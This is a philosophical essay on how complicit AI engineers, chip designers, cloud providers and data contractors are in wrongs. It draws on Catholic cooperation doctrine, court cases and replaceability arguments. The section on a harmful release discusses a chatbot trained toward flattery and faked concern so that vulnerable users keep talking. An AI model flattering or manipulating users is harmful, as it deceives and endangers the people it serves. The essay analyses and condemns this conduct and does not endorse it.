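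Suppose the engineer's software searches intelligence reports and shows officers a ranked list of possible targets. He doesn't want them to bomb a school, and he would be relieved if they checked every entry, so his cooperation in a careless strike is material. It is also mediate, because the officers order the strike, but proximate, because once the list is on the screen, the strike needs little more than their approval. On the first day of the bombardment, the military hit an average of at least one target every minute and a half, though many officers presumably shared the checking. An engineer who knows how quickly they approve targets can't treat their approval as a free choice that distances him from the result.

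He therefore needs a strong reason. Helping a country defend itself or making strikes more accurate might be strong enough, but his salary would not be if he could earn a living elsewhere.

Suppose the customer asks the engineer to remove the approval step so that the model can fire by itself. If the scholars are right, this feature serves only a wrongful use. The engineer would test it, and if the model failed to fire, he would fix it. Like the midwife, he is trying to make it work, so his cooperation is formal even if he only wrote the code.

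Most integration work is less clear-cut than that. Leo sets out requirements for military systems that the engineer could apply to his own designs. People must be able to reconstruct how a decision was made, someone must keep "effective, self-aware and responsible" control over lethal force, and speed should never be the overriding aim. An engineer who keeps a good log and gives officers time to question the list makes a careless strike less likely. If the contract pays him to shorten the review until nobody can do it properly, he is helping to produce the carelessness and comes close to intending it.

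The reinforcement learning engineer is much further from any particular strike. Her model does homework and drafts contracts as well as ranking targets, and several other people make choices between her work and a strike. She may not even count as cooperating. On Oderberg's account, a helper cooperates only if the principal has already decided to commit the wrong, and many of the people who will misuse her model haven't yet thought of doing so.

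This protects her less than it seems to, because the doctrine of double effect applies to any harm she foresees, no matter when someone decides on it. She still needs a good enough reason to go ahead, and the ordinary benefits of a widely useful model probably provide one. If her manager asks her to train the model specifically to pick targets, her position is much closer to the integration engineer's.

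### A release the lab knows to be harmful

The states suing OpenAI allege that it made ChatGPT overly agreeable so that users would stay longer. If a lab does this knowing that it will hurt people, the lab itself is the principal, acting through whoever approved the release, even if nobody misuses the product. Leo similarly denies that AI is morally neutral. He argues that a system whose design treats some lives as less worthy is already more than a tool that people might use well or badly, so people must also examine how its makers designed it.

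How close the reinforcement learning engineer is to this wrong depends on what she trained. Her help is extremely close if she wrote the grader that rewarded agreeable answers. If she improved the chatbot's mathematics, her help is remote, because she made the chatbot more attractive to customers but had no part in the flattery.

Whether her cooperation is also formal depends on the grader's purpose. She may have rewarded the answers that users rated highly, without realising that people tend to like flattery. In that case she intended to make the chatbot helpful, and the question is whether she was negligent. Leo observes that developers "cultivate" these systems rather than design every detail, and that even they have a limited understanding of how the systems work. An honest mistake is therefore believable at first, but less so once users' families start to complain. An engineer who leaves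 the grader unchanged after that knows what she is helping to do.

If, on the other hand, she set out to keep lonely people talking by having the chatbot fake concern for them, she intended to manipulate them. That is wrong whether or not she foresaw that anyone would become paranoid, and it makes her more accurately one of the principals than a cooperator.

The integration engineer has little to do with a consumer chatbot, but he could be central to a different kind of harmful release. Suppose a lab agreed with Amodei that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, but sold a model for that purpose anyway. The engineer who installed it would be making the delivery himself, which is immediate cooperation in the lab's wrong. If he knew what the lab knew, he could not defend his cooperation by saying that the officers were responsible for how they used the weapon.

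### Building systems that endanger everyone

Building something dangerous is sometimes acceptable, as with dams above towns and some research on viruses. It is wrong if the benefits do not justify the danger, or if the builders skip reasonable precautions. Whether a frontier lab's work is wrong in this way depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is, which informed people dispute. An engineer who concludes that her lab is justified in building its AI systems is not cooperating in a wrong of this kind, though she might still be complicit in a harmful release.

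Leo describes the wrong differently, as "armed" competition, a race for ever more powerful algorithms and larger datasets that people run in order to dominate rivals commercially or politically. He says that disarming AI does not mean rejecting technology, and he defends a slower pace as responsible care rather than opposition to progress. This account is incomplete, because it implies that a lab could build powerful models without doing wrong if it were not trying to dominate anyone, and such a lab could still be reckless.

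If building the system is wrong, the reinforcement learning engineer is closer to the wrong than the integration engineer is. The integration engineer's contract brings in money and may encourage the lab to build more, but many decisions come between his work and the next model. The reinforcement learning engineer is building the system herself rather than supplying a tool for others to build it with, and her work increases the capability that makes the model dangerous.

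That looks like immediate cooperation, which Oderberg thinks is always impermissible. A bricklayer working on a dam that its owner expects to collapse would be in a similar position. The engineer might try to avoid this severe conclusion by describing the wrong more narrowly. Perhaps the lab wrongs people only when it trains a new model before it can control the current one. Work on the current model would then prepare for the wrong without being part of it, so her cooperation would be mediate, though still proximate.

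She might also doubt that Oderberg's rule applies to risks. It is most convincing for attacks on people, and some of the old textbooks relaxed it for property. It would be strange to forbid someone from laying a single brick in a dam that has a tiny, unjustified chance of leaking. But a danger to everyone's life is serious, so this objection helps her only if the chance of catastrophe is very small.

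### Sharing the lab's goal and accepting the risk

If a lab's goal is to build AI that benefits everyone, an engineer does not share a wrongful intention just by sharing that goal. Wrongdoers often have decent goals. The owner of the metal-plating company wants to save money, and his driver could want that too without wanting the river poisoned. The driver's cooperation would become formal if she wanted him to save money by dumping the waste.

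Suppose a man is driving home drunk with two friends in the car, neither of whom wants a crash. Anna urges him on because a taxi would take an hour. Ben would much rather wait for the taxi and has asked the driver to stop, but the driver refused and is getting lost, so Ben is reading out directions. Both friends want to get home and are in the same danger. Anna's cooperation is formal because she wants the man to drive drunk so that she gets home sooner, while Ben's is material because he does not want him to.

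An engineer is like Ben if she would be just as happy for her lab to finish its model three years later with better safeguards. She is like Anna if she wants the lab to skip the safeguards and release the model now because a rival is about to release one. She may have excellent reasons for wanting powerful AI, but she has adopted the part of the plan that makes it wrong.

A lab can accept a risk without intending it. As with the two bomber pilots, the test is whether the plan would fail without the bad effect. If someone proved that a lab's models could never cause a catastrophe, the lab could carry on as before and would presumably welcome the news. By contrast, a state that builds nuclear warheads to deter an enemy needs them to be dangerous. A lab that trained a model to attack computer networks in order to frighten rival states would likewise need the model to be dangerous.

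A lab that risks other people's lives can be guilty without intending harm, just as a drunk driver is guilty even though he doesn't intend to hit anyone. Under the doctrine of double effect, a lab acts wrongly if it creates a danger without a good enough reason. The lab does intend to go ahead in spite of the danger. If that choice is wrong, an employee who wants the lab to make it intends a wrong, even if she dreads the catastrophe.

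Someone who follows Grisez could reply that formal cooperation requires the helper to share a bad intention, and that a reckless person has bad judgement but no bad intention. Cooperation in recklessness would then always be material. Anna's case is a good reason to reject this. She wants the man to do what he should not do, and it would be odd to say that her part differs from Ben's only in degree.

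### Staff who reject the goal but do the work

Some engineers at frontier labs believe their employers are moving dangerously fast but keep improving the models. If the lab is reckless, such an engineer's cooperation in its recklessness is material, because she doesn't want the lab to go ahead on these terms and would be relieved if a regulator stopped it. Her salary doesn't depend on the danger, since the lab could pay her the same to work more slowly.

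Her pay could change this verdict. Suppose the lab offers her a bonus for meeting a release date that it can meet only by skipping safety tests. If she accepts the offer and works towards that date, she needs the lab to skip the tests, and she is in the same position as a driver who takes a share of the savings on each dumped load. The case of ordinary company shares is less clear. They reward her for the lab's success, which need not come from recklessness, but they also give her a reason to stop noticing the lab's recklessness.

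Publicly opposing a wrong helps to show that someone does not share its aim. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records. Speaking out also makes it harder for onlookers to take a respected engineer's presence at a lab as approval of everything it does, though her work remains just as close to the wrong.

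The closer an employee's work is to the harm, the stronger the reason she needs for doing it. A cook in the lab's canteen may think the project is reckless and still serve lunch with a clear conscience, because feeding people has very little to do with training models. An engineer who keeps the training computers running is considerably closer. A reinforcement learning engineer is helping to build the models, or doing something very close to it. If the danger is serious and unjustified, a high salary will not excuse her, especially if she could find other good work within a few months. A parent whose child would lose essential medical care if she quit has a better reason, though even that is hard to weigh against a danger to everyone. To justify staying, the engineer will probably have to show that her presence reduces the danger.

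### Church guidance and the Pantex workers

Leo writes that people who develop AI bear "a particular ethical and spiritual responsibility", because every design choice reflects a view of humanity. He asks them to be transparent and to take responsibility for the communities they affect. When AI is used in war, he wants the people who "design, train, authorize and employ" it to answer for their decisions, and those people must include both engineers. He also warns researchers that if they look only at their own sector, they risk "cooperating — perhaps unknowingly" in projects that fuel violence and domination.

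Someone who doesn't know about a wrong can't share the intention behind it, so unknowing cooperation can only be material. Leo does not draw that distinction in these passages, and he does not say how closely a developer can be involved in a wrong before the involvement is unacceptable, or when a developer should resign. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments published in January 2025, likewise asks for accountability at each stage of AI-assisted decisions and raises grave concerns about autonomous weapons, but it gives an individual engineer no test for when to refuse. The fourteen scholars praise a company for refusing, but they don't discuss what its staff should have done if it had agreed.

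The Pantex plant near Amarillo, Texas, was the final assembly point for US nuclear weapons and employed about 2,400 people. When the government approved production of the neutron bomb in August 1981, Bishop Leroy Matthiesen urged people who made and stockpiled nuclear bombs "to resign from such activities, and to seek employment in peaceful pursuits". The Texas Observer (1981) printed his full statement, in which this was the only sentence about resigning.

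Matthiesen was slow to reach this view. As a parish priest near the plant, he had tried to reassure workers who had doubts. Nearly thirty years later, he explained in U.S. Catholic's *Let’s drop the bomb* what had changed his mind. A deacon who worked at Pantex had come with his wife to ask whether the job was morally acceptable, and the archbishop of Seattle had condemned a base for submarines that carried warheads from the plant. Matthiesen asked himself what he should think about assembling the weapons if it was immoral to possess them.

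He was right to begin by asking what the wrong was. If the wrong is using a warhead against a city, an assembler is a mediate cooperator in something that may never happen. If the wrong is making or possessing the warhead, the assembler is taking part in it. Matthiesen seems to have taken the stricter view, since he told The Texas Observer that working on the bomb was no different from working in an abortion clinic, because both meant taking life. But he also granted "some validity" to the idea that the bomb would deter an attack. His comparison with abortion is unconvincing if a warhead's purpose is to prevent war.

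According to *Cold War Anxieties, Patriotism, and Religious Antinuclearism in the Texas Panhandle*, only one worker took the bishop's advice and resigned, and critics accused him of being a Russian spy. The plant paid well, and many employees were proud of working there. Their reaction suggests that telling individuals to resign is a poor way to close a plant, though it doesn't show that the bishop was wrong.

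The bishops of Texas backed him unanimously, and that November the national bishops' conference appointed a committee to study nuclear weapons. When the bishops met in Chicago in May 1983 to finish the resulting letter, a majority voted provisionally to condemn the weapons outright. The next day, as Matthiesen recalls, they changed the text to match the Vatican's position and accepted the weapons as a temporary deterrent, on strict conditions.

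The bishops' advice to arms workers was correspondingly cautious. In *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops told people in the defence industries, "We do not presume or pretend that clear answers exist". The bishops expected workers' consciences to differ and promised support both to those who left and to those who stayed and kept examining their work. Time's *America's Roman Catholic leadership denounces nuclear weapons* quoted a much sterner message to workers in nuclear arms factories, probably from an earlier draft: "We have judged immoral even the threat to use such weapons."

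In *Excerpts from The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the U.S. Conference of Catholic Bishops claimed less authority over technical means than over principles, because people who abhor the same injustice can sincerely disagree about how to end it. The bishops also supported people who refuse to serve in a particular war because of its aims or methods. By the same reasoning, an integration engineer could refuse one military contract without having to reject all military work.

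The bishops were harder on scientists, writing that some had built weapons believing these would make war unthinkable, and had looked back with deep remorse. They added that such efforts had always proved "illusory". That is too sweeping, since it assumes that nuclear deterrence has never prevented a war, but an engineer who hopes to make the world safer by building a dangerous system first should take the warning seriously.

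Pope Francis later went further than the 1983 letter and declared that even possessing nuclear weapons is immoral. Archbishop John Wester describes the change in the Arms Control Association's *Making the Case That Nuclear Weapons Are Immoral* and says he had found the bishops' earlier acceptance of deterrence plausible. If Francis was right, someone who assembles warheads at Pantex for the US arsenal is taking part in the wrong itself, whereas by the bishops' 1983 standard that person could have been helping with a policy that was permissible for the time being.

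## Chipmakers, cloud providers and data contractors

Many people who supply AI companies have a much vaguer idea of where their work ends up than the workers at Pantex, who knew they were assembling warheads. One developer compared himself to the maker of a pipe-making machine. He said that if somebody used the machine to make gun barrels, he wouldn't know how to stop the harm, "because I didn't make the gun."

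*Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* (Widder and Nafus, 2022) draws on 27 interviews with people who build AI in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa. The participants included employees of eight companies, from small start-ups to multinationals with more than 100,000 staff, as well as four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. All but one were men. They consistently accepted that AI could do harm, but they thought that dealing with it was the job of someone else, almost always someone outside their own team.

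Widder and Nafus connect this attitude with modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained parts that a programmer can use without knowing how they work inside. Programmers then come to think about people the same way. One participant, who built demonstrations of machine translation, did not take full responsibility for the software framework he had borrowed, and thought that final responsibility for biased translations lay with the client who deployed the service. Even people close to the end user placed responsibility elsewhere. A technical lead whose company made virtual reality software for defence clients was glad that programme managers stood between the engineers and the customers.

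Outside their role as engineers, participants found this harder to keep up. When acquaintances asked one man whether his work was getting people killed by drones, he felt he couldn't honestly deny that people had used AI for that. The only woman in the study had watched a client's footage of garment workers who worked from six in the morning to nine at night. She realised the system would report their breaks as idleness, and her team neglected the project until the client gave up. Another team removed tools that would have made it easy to turn face detection into facial recognition, though somebody could still have built it with more work.

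Widder and Nafus's 27 interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, and they took place before ChatGPT existed. But the attitudes have lasted. In *No One to Blame* (2026), a machine learning engineer says a developer might think, "I am just using someone else's component." That is sometimes a good excuse, but it is hard to say when.

### How suppliers differ from lab staff

Suppliers often make general-purpose products. A processor that trains a chatbot can also run weather forecasts, so designing it makes sense even if no one uses it to do wrong. The same reasoning doesn't apply to designing a feature that a customer requests and that is useful only for wrongdoing.

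Suppliers also tend to have many customers, and nobody can supervise thousands of them closely. One of Widder and Nafus's participants knew all his clients and was confident that none of them did harm, but he expected to lose track if he ever had 10,000. A team that serves a single large account can't make this argument, because its members know whom they work for and would have nothing to do if that customer left.

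Other people's free choices usually come between a supplier's work and any harm. But those choices do little to excuse a supplier who can confidently predict them. A shopkeeper, for example, has little excuse for selling a knife to a customer who has told him whom he plans to stab.

Finally, suppliers usually know less. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) explains why organisations that use AI may be unaware of risks from further up the supply chain. Companies keep information confidential, they may not realise that they have created a risk, and some risks appear only when components from different companies interact. Suppliers face much the same obstacles in learning about risks further down the chain. But they can no longer use ignorance as an excuse when a journalist publishes the facts, or when an order is so odd that it has only one plausible explanation.

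Sometimes none of these differences exist. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) describes allegations by members of Falun Gong, a Chinese spiritual movement, against the American technology company Cisco. They allege that the Chinese Communist Party wanted a nationwide system to track Falun Gong members online, but Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it. According to the plaintiffs, Cisco won the work after promising to tailor the system to the party's campaign against the movement. They say its engineers in California then helped create software that identified individual members from their internet activity, and that police used the results to arrest and torture thousands of people.

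No court has decided whether these allegations are true. If they are, the team designed the software to find Falun Gong members for one known client, which had already decided to persecute them. An engineer who improved the software's accuracy at recognising them was trying to make the persecution work, at least as far as identifying the victims. A colleague who knew only that he was fixing a network switch was in a very different position.

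The first engineer might say that she disliked the project and was afraid of losing her job. Farrell (2019), in *Does the Principle of Cooperation in Wrongdoing Work When Assessing Economic Complicity?*, considers a similar case in which a car executive orders devices that cheat emissions tests, and a subordinate who finds this irresponsible has them installed anyway to protect her career. Farrell, who follows the stricter reading of Liguori, counts this as formal cooperation because the executive intends the devices to be installed. The company's sales staff cooperate only materially, because selling cars makes sense without the cheating. On the permissive reading, the subordinate's help might also be material, but protecting her career would hardly justify it.

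### Microsoft and the Israeli military

Staff at Microsoft faced a less clear-cut case. The New Arab recounts that the Israeli defence ministry was a customer of Azure, the company's cloud platform, and that the Associated Press published an investigation into the military's use of it in February 2025. A staff group called No Azure for Apartheid protested at the company's fiftieth-anniversary event and at its developer conference. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft moves to block Israeli military from using some Azure cloud*, Microsoft fired five employees in connection with the protests. The New Arab reports that a dozen people were fired or arrested.

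On 6 August 2025 The Guardian reported claims that the Israeli military was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft announced a review nine days later. That month workers, former employees and local activists set up an encampment at its headquarters. On 25 September Microsoft's president told staff that the review had found evidence for parts of the story, including records of the Israeli defence ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services (Smith 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). He said Microsoft had therefore disabled specific cloud and AI services for one unit in the ministry, but would continue its cybersecurity work for Israel.

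Smith added that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not get without violating its customers' privacy. This is a reasonable excuse for not knowing, because a cloud company that read its customers' files to check for surveillance would be carrying out surveillance itself. But Microsoft found its evidence in its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, which it could have searched much earlier. By Thompson's test, ignorance does not excuse an executive who could have looked and didn't.

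Some employees were more responsible than others. An engineer who kept Azure running for everyone was a remote cooperator in whatever the unit did, and her ordinary reasons for doing the job were probably enough to justify it. Anyone who managed the unit's storage was much more closely involved. If the allegations were accurate and he had read them, he could no longer claim to be just storing files, though he might reasonably have waited a few weeks for the review.

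The protesters may have influenced the decision, but the memo doesn't establish that they did. Smith acknowledged that many employees cared about the subject and credited The Guardian with helping the review. In June 2026 Microsoft announced stricter human rights checks on its dealings with security agencies worldwide and new channels for staff to report concerns, according to *After the storm over the IDF and 8200*, a Hebrew article by Adelson (2026) for the Israeli news site ynet. A confidential channel is useful to an engineer who suspects something is wrong but can't see what the customer is doing.

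Some critics thought this was not enough. A Microsoft technician in Italy resigned, accusing the company of complicity in crimes in Gaza and telling colleagues that the people who build its technology have power and responsibility, as ynet's *Join a workers' intifada* (2026) reports. In August 2026 the organisers of the encampment still wanted Microsoft to cut its ties with the Israeli military, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026). If the wrong is mass surveillance, ending the services used for it ends Microsoft's most direct contribution. A critic who also objects to the cybersecurity work has to argue that the wrong is broader, for example that the military's whole campaign is unjust. Even then, protecting a ministry from hackers would contribute less directly than storing its surveillance records, and would do more good.

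### What courts mean by knowledge and substantial help

Courts have decided similar questions about suppliers, though they decide whom to punish or make pay, which is a narrower question than who acted wrongly. In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried three men from Tesch & Stabenow, a firm that arranged supplies of the poison gas Zyklon B. The gas had a legitimate use in killing lice, but the SS also used it to murder prisoners at Auschwitz. *The Zyklon B Case*, the official report of the trial, records that the owner's lawyer argued that supplying a material with legitimate uses was no war crime.

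The judge advocate, who advised the court on the law, told its members they had to be sure that someone had used Zyklon B to kill Allied nationals, that the firm had supplied the gas, and that the accused had known what it was for. The court convicted the owner, Bruno Tesch, and his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and both men were hanged. A product's innocent uses don't protect a supplier who knows the buyer will use it for a crime.

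There was testimony that Tesch had written about killing people with the gas and had offered to train SS men to do it. There was no comparable evidence against Weinbacher, so the prosecution argued that he ran the firm for up to 200 days a year and must have known what Tesch knew. By early 1944 nearly two tons of gas a month were going to Auschwitz. Weinbacher's lawyer replied that killing people took far less gas than killing insects, so the quantities would not have made anyone suspicious. This was a fair point about the quantities, and hanging a man on such an inference is troubling. But the court's general approach is sensible, because someone in charge of a business shouldn't be able to establish his ignorance just by saying that he never looked at the figures.

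The third man, the technician Joachim Drosihn, was acquitted. The judge advocate had said that Drosihn could not be guilty, whatever he knew, unless he was in a position to influence or prevent the supply to Auschwitz. Under the cooperation framework, a technician without that power could still be complicit. If he had known about the murders and kept servicing equipment that helped the SS commit them, he would have needed an extremely strong reason.

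In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court considered much more general help. Relatives of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that covers anyone who aids terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The companies knew that the group used their sites to recruit and raise money, but the court unanimously ruled for them. It held that greater knowledge can make up for less substantial help, and vice versa, but that the helper must consciously take part in the wrong. The companies had given the group the same service as everyone else and had no special connection with the attack. The court left open whether a supplier might be liable for providing a routine service in an unusual way, or for selling terrorists something especially dangerous.

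By this standard, a company that sells the same chip to any buyer resembles Twitter, but a team that builds a surveillance system for a particular customer does not. Judges have a practical reason to be lenient with companies that serve everyone, because otherwise every telephone company would be liable for the crimes its customers plan by phone. An engineer deciding what to work on doesn't set a legal precedent, so she can hold herself to a stricter standard.

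The *Cisco* ruling of 23 June 2026 provides even less moral guidance. The plaintiffs had relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in US courts. The US Supreme Court held, six to three, that judges may not create new rights to sue under it, because that power belongs to Congress. It also held that a separate law against torture doesn't cover people who only help torturers. The justices did not decide what Cisco had known or how much it had helped. *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) explains that the decision largely ends the risk of such lawsuits for multinational companies. Their engineers now have less reason to expect that a court will rule on whether they did wrong.

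### The chip designer

The chip designer does not intend any misuse of her processors, so her cooperation in a wrongful military strike or a harmful chatbot is material. It is also about as remote as cooperation gets, because lab staff, executives and customers all make their own choices before her work contributes to any harm. Liking the job is therefore probably enough to justify doing it.

Her position is more difficult if the wrong is building systems that endanger everyone. She is supplying a tool for that work rather than doing it, so her cooperation is still mediate, and fairly remote if the chip has many other uses. But suppose no other company can make a processor fast enough to train the next generation of models, and a rival would need several years to catch up. A lab could replace a reinforcement learning engineer who left, but it could not train those models without the processors.

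Under this framework, remote help needs a weaker reason, but help that the principal can't do without needs a stronger one, and nobody has said how to weigh these two factors against each other. The supplier, whose help is remote but indispensable, might therefore need a better justification than the engineer who is making the dangerous model. That seems odd if complicity is about involvement, because the engineer is clearly more involved.

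Considering the company and the designer separately removes part of the oddity. The company is indispensable, but she is probably one of several hundred designers and could be replaced fairly easily. The strong reason is therefore required of the executives who choose the company's customers, and who can refuse a sale or attach conditions to it. The judge advocate's question about Drosihn applies here, because someone who can't affect who gets the product has less to answer for than someone who can. There may be a few specialists whose departure would delay a chip by a year, and they are closer to the executives' position.

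Farrell offers another way to explain how a distant cause can be important. An architect may never visit the building site, yet she contributes more to the house than the bricklayers do, because they are carrying out her design. Counting the steps between a person and the result is therefore misleading when everyone in between is following her plan. Tesch's firm was in some ways like the architect. The manufacturer sent the gas straight to the customer, but did so because the firm had taken the order, and the firm was the exclusive agent for the region that included Auschwitz.

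A chip designer is usually less like an architect, in this sense, than like someone who makes drills, which builders can use to put up a house or knock one down. So Farrell's distinction doesn't make her the main cause of what a lab builds, even if the lab can't build anything without her. She would be closer to an architect if she and the lab's engineers designed a processor together for one particular model, because she would then be shaping the project. Working for a different company would do little to excuse her in that case. Under the framework, an ordinary designer is judged leniently, but the executives of an indispensable supplier should be judged much more strictly than the word "remote" suggests.

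### The training-data contractor

The contractor who writes solutions to chemistry problems is closer to the model than the chip designer is, because the lab trains the model directly on his answers. But teaching chemistry is good, his answers are a tiny part of the training data, and he may not know which lab ordered them. If a poisoner later learns something from the model, the contractor's help was material and remote, so it needs very little justification.

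He may learn more from the tasks than from the agency. If one calls for instructions for making a nerve agent without attracting attention, he doesn't need to know the client's name to see the danger. There could be an innocent explanation, such as a lab that wants examples of requests its model should refuse. He should ask, and if nobody gives him a believable answer, he should turn the task down.

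Low pay on its own makes him more responsible, because he would lose little by leaving and so has a weaker reason to stay. Having no alternative is a better defence. If refusing the work means that his children go without food, he has a far stronger reason to continue than a lab engineer who could find another good job within months. That reason can make remote cooperation in a serious wrong permissible, rather than wrong but forgivable. But if the task is to write the nerve agent instructions for a customer who means to use them, helping is still wrong, though hunger may reduce his blame.

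Someone may also be wronging the contractor. In a summary of the interview study for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Widder describes how OpenAI disavowed responsibility for the low pay and poor conditions of the data labellers who had filtered traumatic material out of ChatGPT, on the grounds that a subcontractor employed them. Widder compares this with Nike, which at first said the same about the sweatshops that made its shoes. A lab that won't answer for its contractors is using the contractor's excuse with less justification, because the lab can choose its subcontractors and insist on decent terms, whereas the contractor can't choose what the lab does with his chemistry. The labellers' case also shows that low-paid data work may be some of the most useful safety work in the supply chain.

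### Harms that build up through markets

So far each case has had an identifiable wrongdoer, but some harms arise because many people do things that would be harmless if only one person did them. In *Market Complicity and Christian Ethics*, Barrera, a Catholic priest and ethicist, gives the example of farmers who put antibiotics in animal feed. Together the farms help to breed bacteria that resist the drugs, though no single farm makes the drugs useless. Barrera thinks the traditional framework is indispensable, but that it can't explain why each farmer is complicit, because there are too many causes, no single one is necessary, and nobody is in charge.

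Barrera adapts the philosopher Christopher Kutz's argument that a person who intentionally takes part in a joint action, such as the bombing of Dresden in 1945, is accountable for the result even if his own part made no difference. People in a market have no joint plan, but Barrera thinks they have something similar, a "quasi-participatory" intention to profit from the market and keep it going. He divides their complicity into hard and soft. Hard complicity involves harm that people could have avoided, and is always blameworthy. Soft complicity involves harm that they could hardly avoid, and is blameworthy only if they then do nothing to relieve it.

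Farrell, defending the older framework, objects that this makes everyone in the market equally responsible, whether or not they did anything wrong. He also thinks Barrera's distinction adds nothing new, because to say that someone could have avoided a harm is roughly to say that she had no proportionate reason for contributing to it. Some of Barrera's examples don't need a theory of complicity. For example, a person who borrows more than she can repay is acting irresponsibly, whatever happens to the national currency.

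Farrell argues that people answer only for harms they could foresee and avoid. If you light a candle to read by and see a stranger using it to light a stick of dynamite, you must stop him. But a shopper can't investigate the origins of everything she buys, so she can reasonably pick a few causes and leave the others. Farrell thinks she should still care about the people whom markets harm, out of solidarity rather than because she is complicit.

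Farrell has the better argument about intention. A shopper who wants cheap coffee doesn't intend the grower's poverty in any useful sense. But his argument from ignorance is far weaker for AI suppliers than for shoppers. A company that sells most of its best processors to a few labs can find out what those labs are doing, and its executives probably know already.

Barrera's account also fits the race between labs better. Suppose each lab buys more processors because its rivals do, and each acts reasonably given what the others do, but together they advance too fast for anyone to make the systems safe. There may then be no principal for the chip designer to cooperate with. Under the principle of double effect, she must still consider the danger she adds, but her share is so small that an ordinary reason would outweigh it. The same is true of everyone else who contributes, so the race continues.

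Barrera would say that the chip designer still owes something. Farrell replies that people are liable to make amends only when they are to blame. The pharmacist with the mislabelled bottle is a counterexample, because she is blameless but, unlike a passer-by, still owes the patient a phone call. Similarly, the chip designer profits from the AI race, so she has more reason than most people to help slow it down, even if it is permissible for her to keep her job. She could start by supporting sales limits that would also bind her company's competitors.

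## The consequentialist view: what difference one engineer makes

A consequentialist would tell the chip designer to worry less about how far she is from the harm and more about what would change if she resigned. Consequentialists judge an act by its expected results, compared with those of the alternatives. To calculate them, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the products. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand people therefore counts as much as the certainty of killing one.

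Consequentialists don't count complicity as a harm in itself. If two jobs would lead to exactly the same deaths, a consequentialist has no reason to prefer one because it is more remote from them. Intentions matter mainly as evidence, because someone who wants a harm will probably cause more of it. Consequentialists also judge blame by its effects, so it makes sense to criticise an engineer if that will make other engineers more careful, but not if it will only make her stubborn.

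A person's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if she does something and what would happen if she didn't. MacAskill (2014), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week by working for a charity. If she turned the job down, the charity would hire someone slightly less efficient, who might save nine. Sophie's counterfactual impact is therefore one life a week rather than ten.

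Subtracting what a replacement would have done also makes harmful jobs look less harmful. Suppose Sophie becomes an engineer at a petrochemical company to give away most of her salary. The company would emit about as much carbon dioxide if someone else had the job, and perhaps more, since the usual applicant cares less about the climate than she does. MacAskill concludes that even the people climate change hurts most would want her to take the job, because her donations might help them and her work leaves them no worse off. He asks only which career does the most good for others, and he thinks people who reject consequentialism should care about that too.

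An engineer at a frontier lab could argue that nobody is worse off because she took the job. A catastrophe would hurt everyone, as climate change does, so the same people would be harmed if someone else did identical work in her place. But this argument holds only if the lab would have found a replacement who did identical work.

### The rest of the sum

Sophie's one life a week leaves out two things. If she takes the charity job, the person who would have had it does something else, and so the full sum is:

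*her effect in the job − her replacement's effect in the job + what the displaced person does instead − the good she would have done elsewhere*

Suppose the displaced charity worker finds another job where he saves six lives a week, while Sophie would have saved three a week in her next-best job. By taking the charity job, she saves a net 10 − 9 + 6 − 3 = 4 lives a week.

Even this is too simple, because the displaced worker will probably take a job that a third person would have had, and so on. Benjamin Todd calls this the Iteration Effect in his thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?* (2012), and argues that a proper analysis has to consider every step in the chain. He wrote it around the time he was setting up 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice to people who want to do good.

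The difference an engineer makes also depends on what the people she displaces care about. *Replaceability with differing priorities* points out that someone who takes a job an equally suitable person would have filled may mostly advance the priorities of the people she displaces. An alignment researcher who narrowly beats another good candidate adds little to the lab's safety work. Her main effect may be to free the other candidate, who might do safety work elsewhere or found a company that builds faster models.

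### Why replacement is only partial

In its early days, 80,000 Hours sometimes told people to compare themselves only with whoever would otherwise get the job, and used this as a partial defence of taking harmful jobs. In 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), Todd corrected this advice and apologised for not doing so sooner. He wrote that "50% of a lot of harm is still a lot of harm." The replaceability argument shows that a person's true effect is smaller than it looks, but not by how much.

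An engineer's decision to take a job can make a difference, partly because the employer may not find anyone else at the same salary. Employers also usually offer the job to the candidate they think is best, and that candidate will probably save more lives at a charity, or do more harm in a harmful job, than the runner-up would.

One more willing worker makes the workforce slightly larger, even where plenty of other people could do the job. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) explains this with supply and demand. When more people want a kind of work, pay falls a little, so employers create some extra jobs and some existing workers leave for better pay elsewhere.

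For example, suppose ten new engineers want to work at frontier labs, and pay falls just enough that the labs create three extra jobs and seven engineers leave. The labs now employ three more people, so each newcomer has added an average of 0.3 jobs. In general, each newcomer adds the employers' response divided by the sum of the employers' and workers' responses, here 3 ÷ (3 + 7). If employers and workers respond equally, each newcomer adds half a job.

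The share of a worker's contribution that would be lost without her varies widely between occupations. It is close to zero where the number of places is fixed, as it is for medical students in Britain, and probably below a half in banking, because bankers can easily move to other industries. In very specialised work it may be close to one, because employers would hire anyone good enough but rarely find such people. A comment on Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* suggests 0.2 to 0.8 for ordinary job markets, which is too high for anyone in them to treat her own contribution as negligible.

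The figure for AI labs is hard to guess. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) takes high salaries and fast hiring as signs that the labs are short of talent. If so, a leading researcher may add almost a whole job's worth of work. But a lab that is short of processors rather than people would gain less from her, and a competent web developer is probably much easier to replace.

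### An example with invented figures

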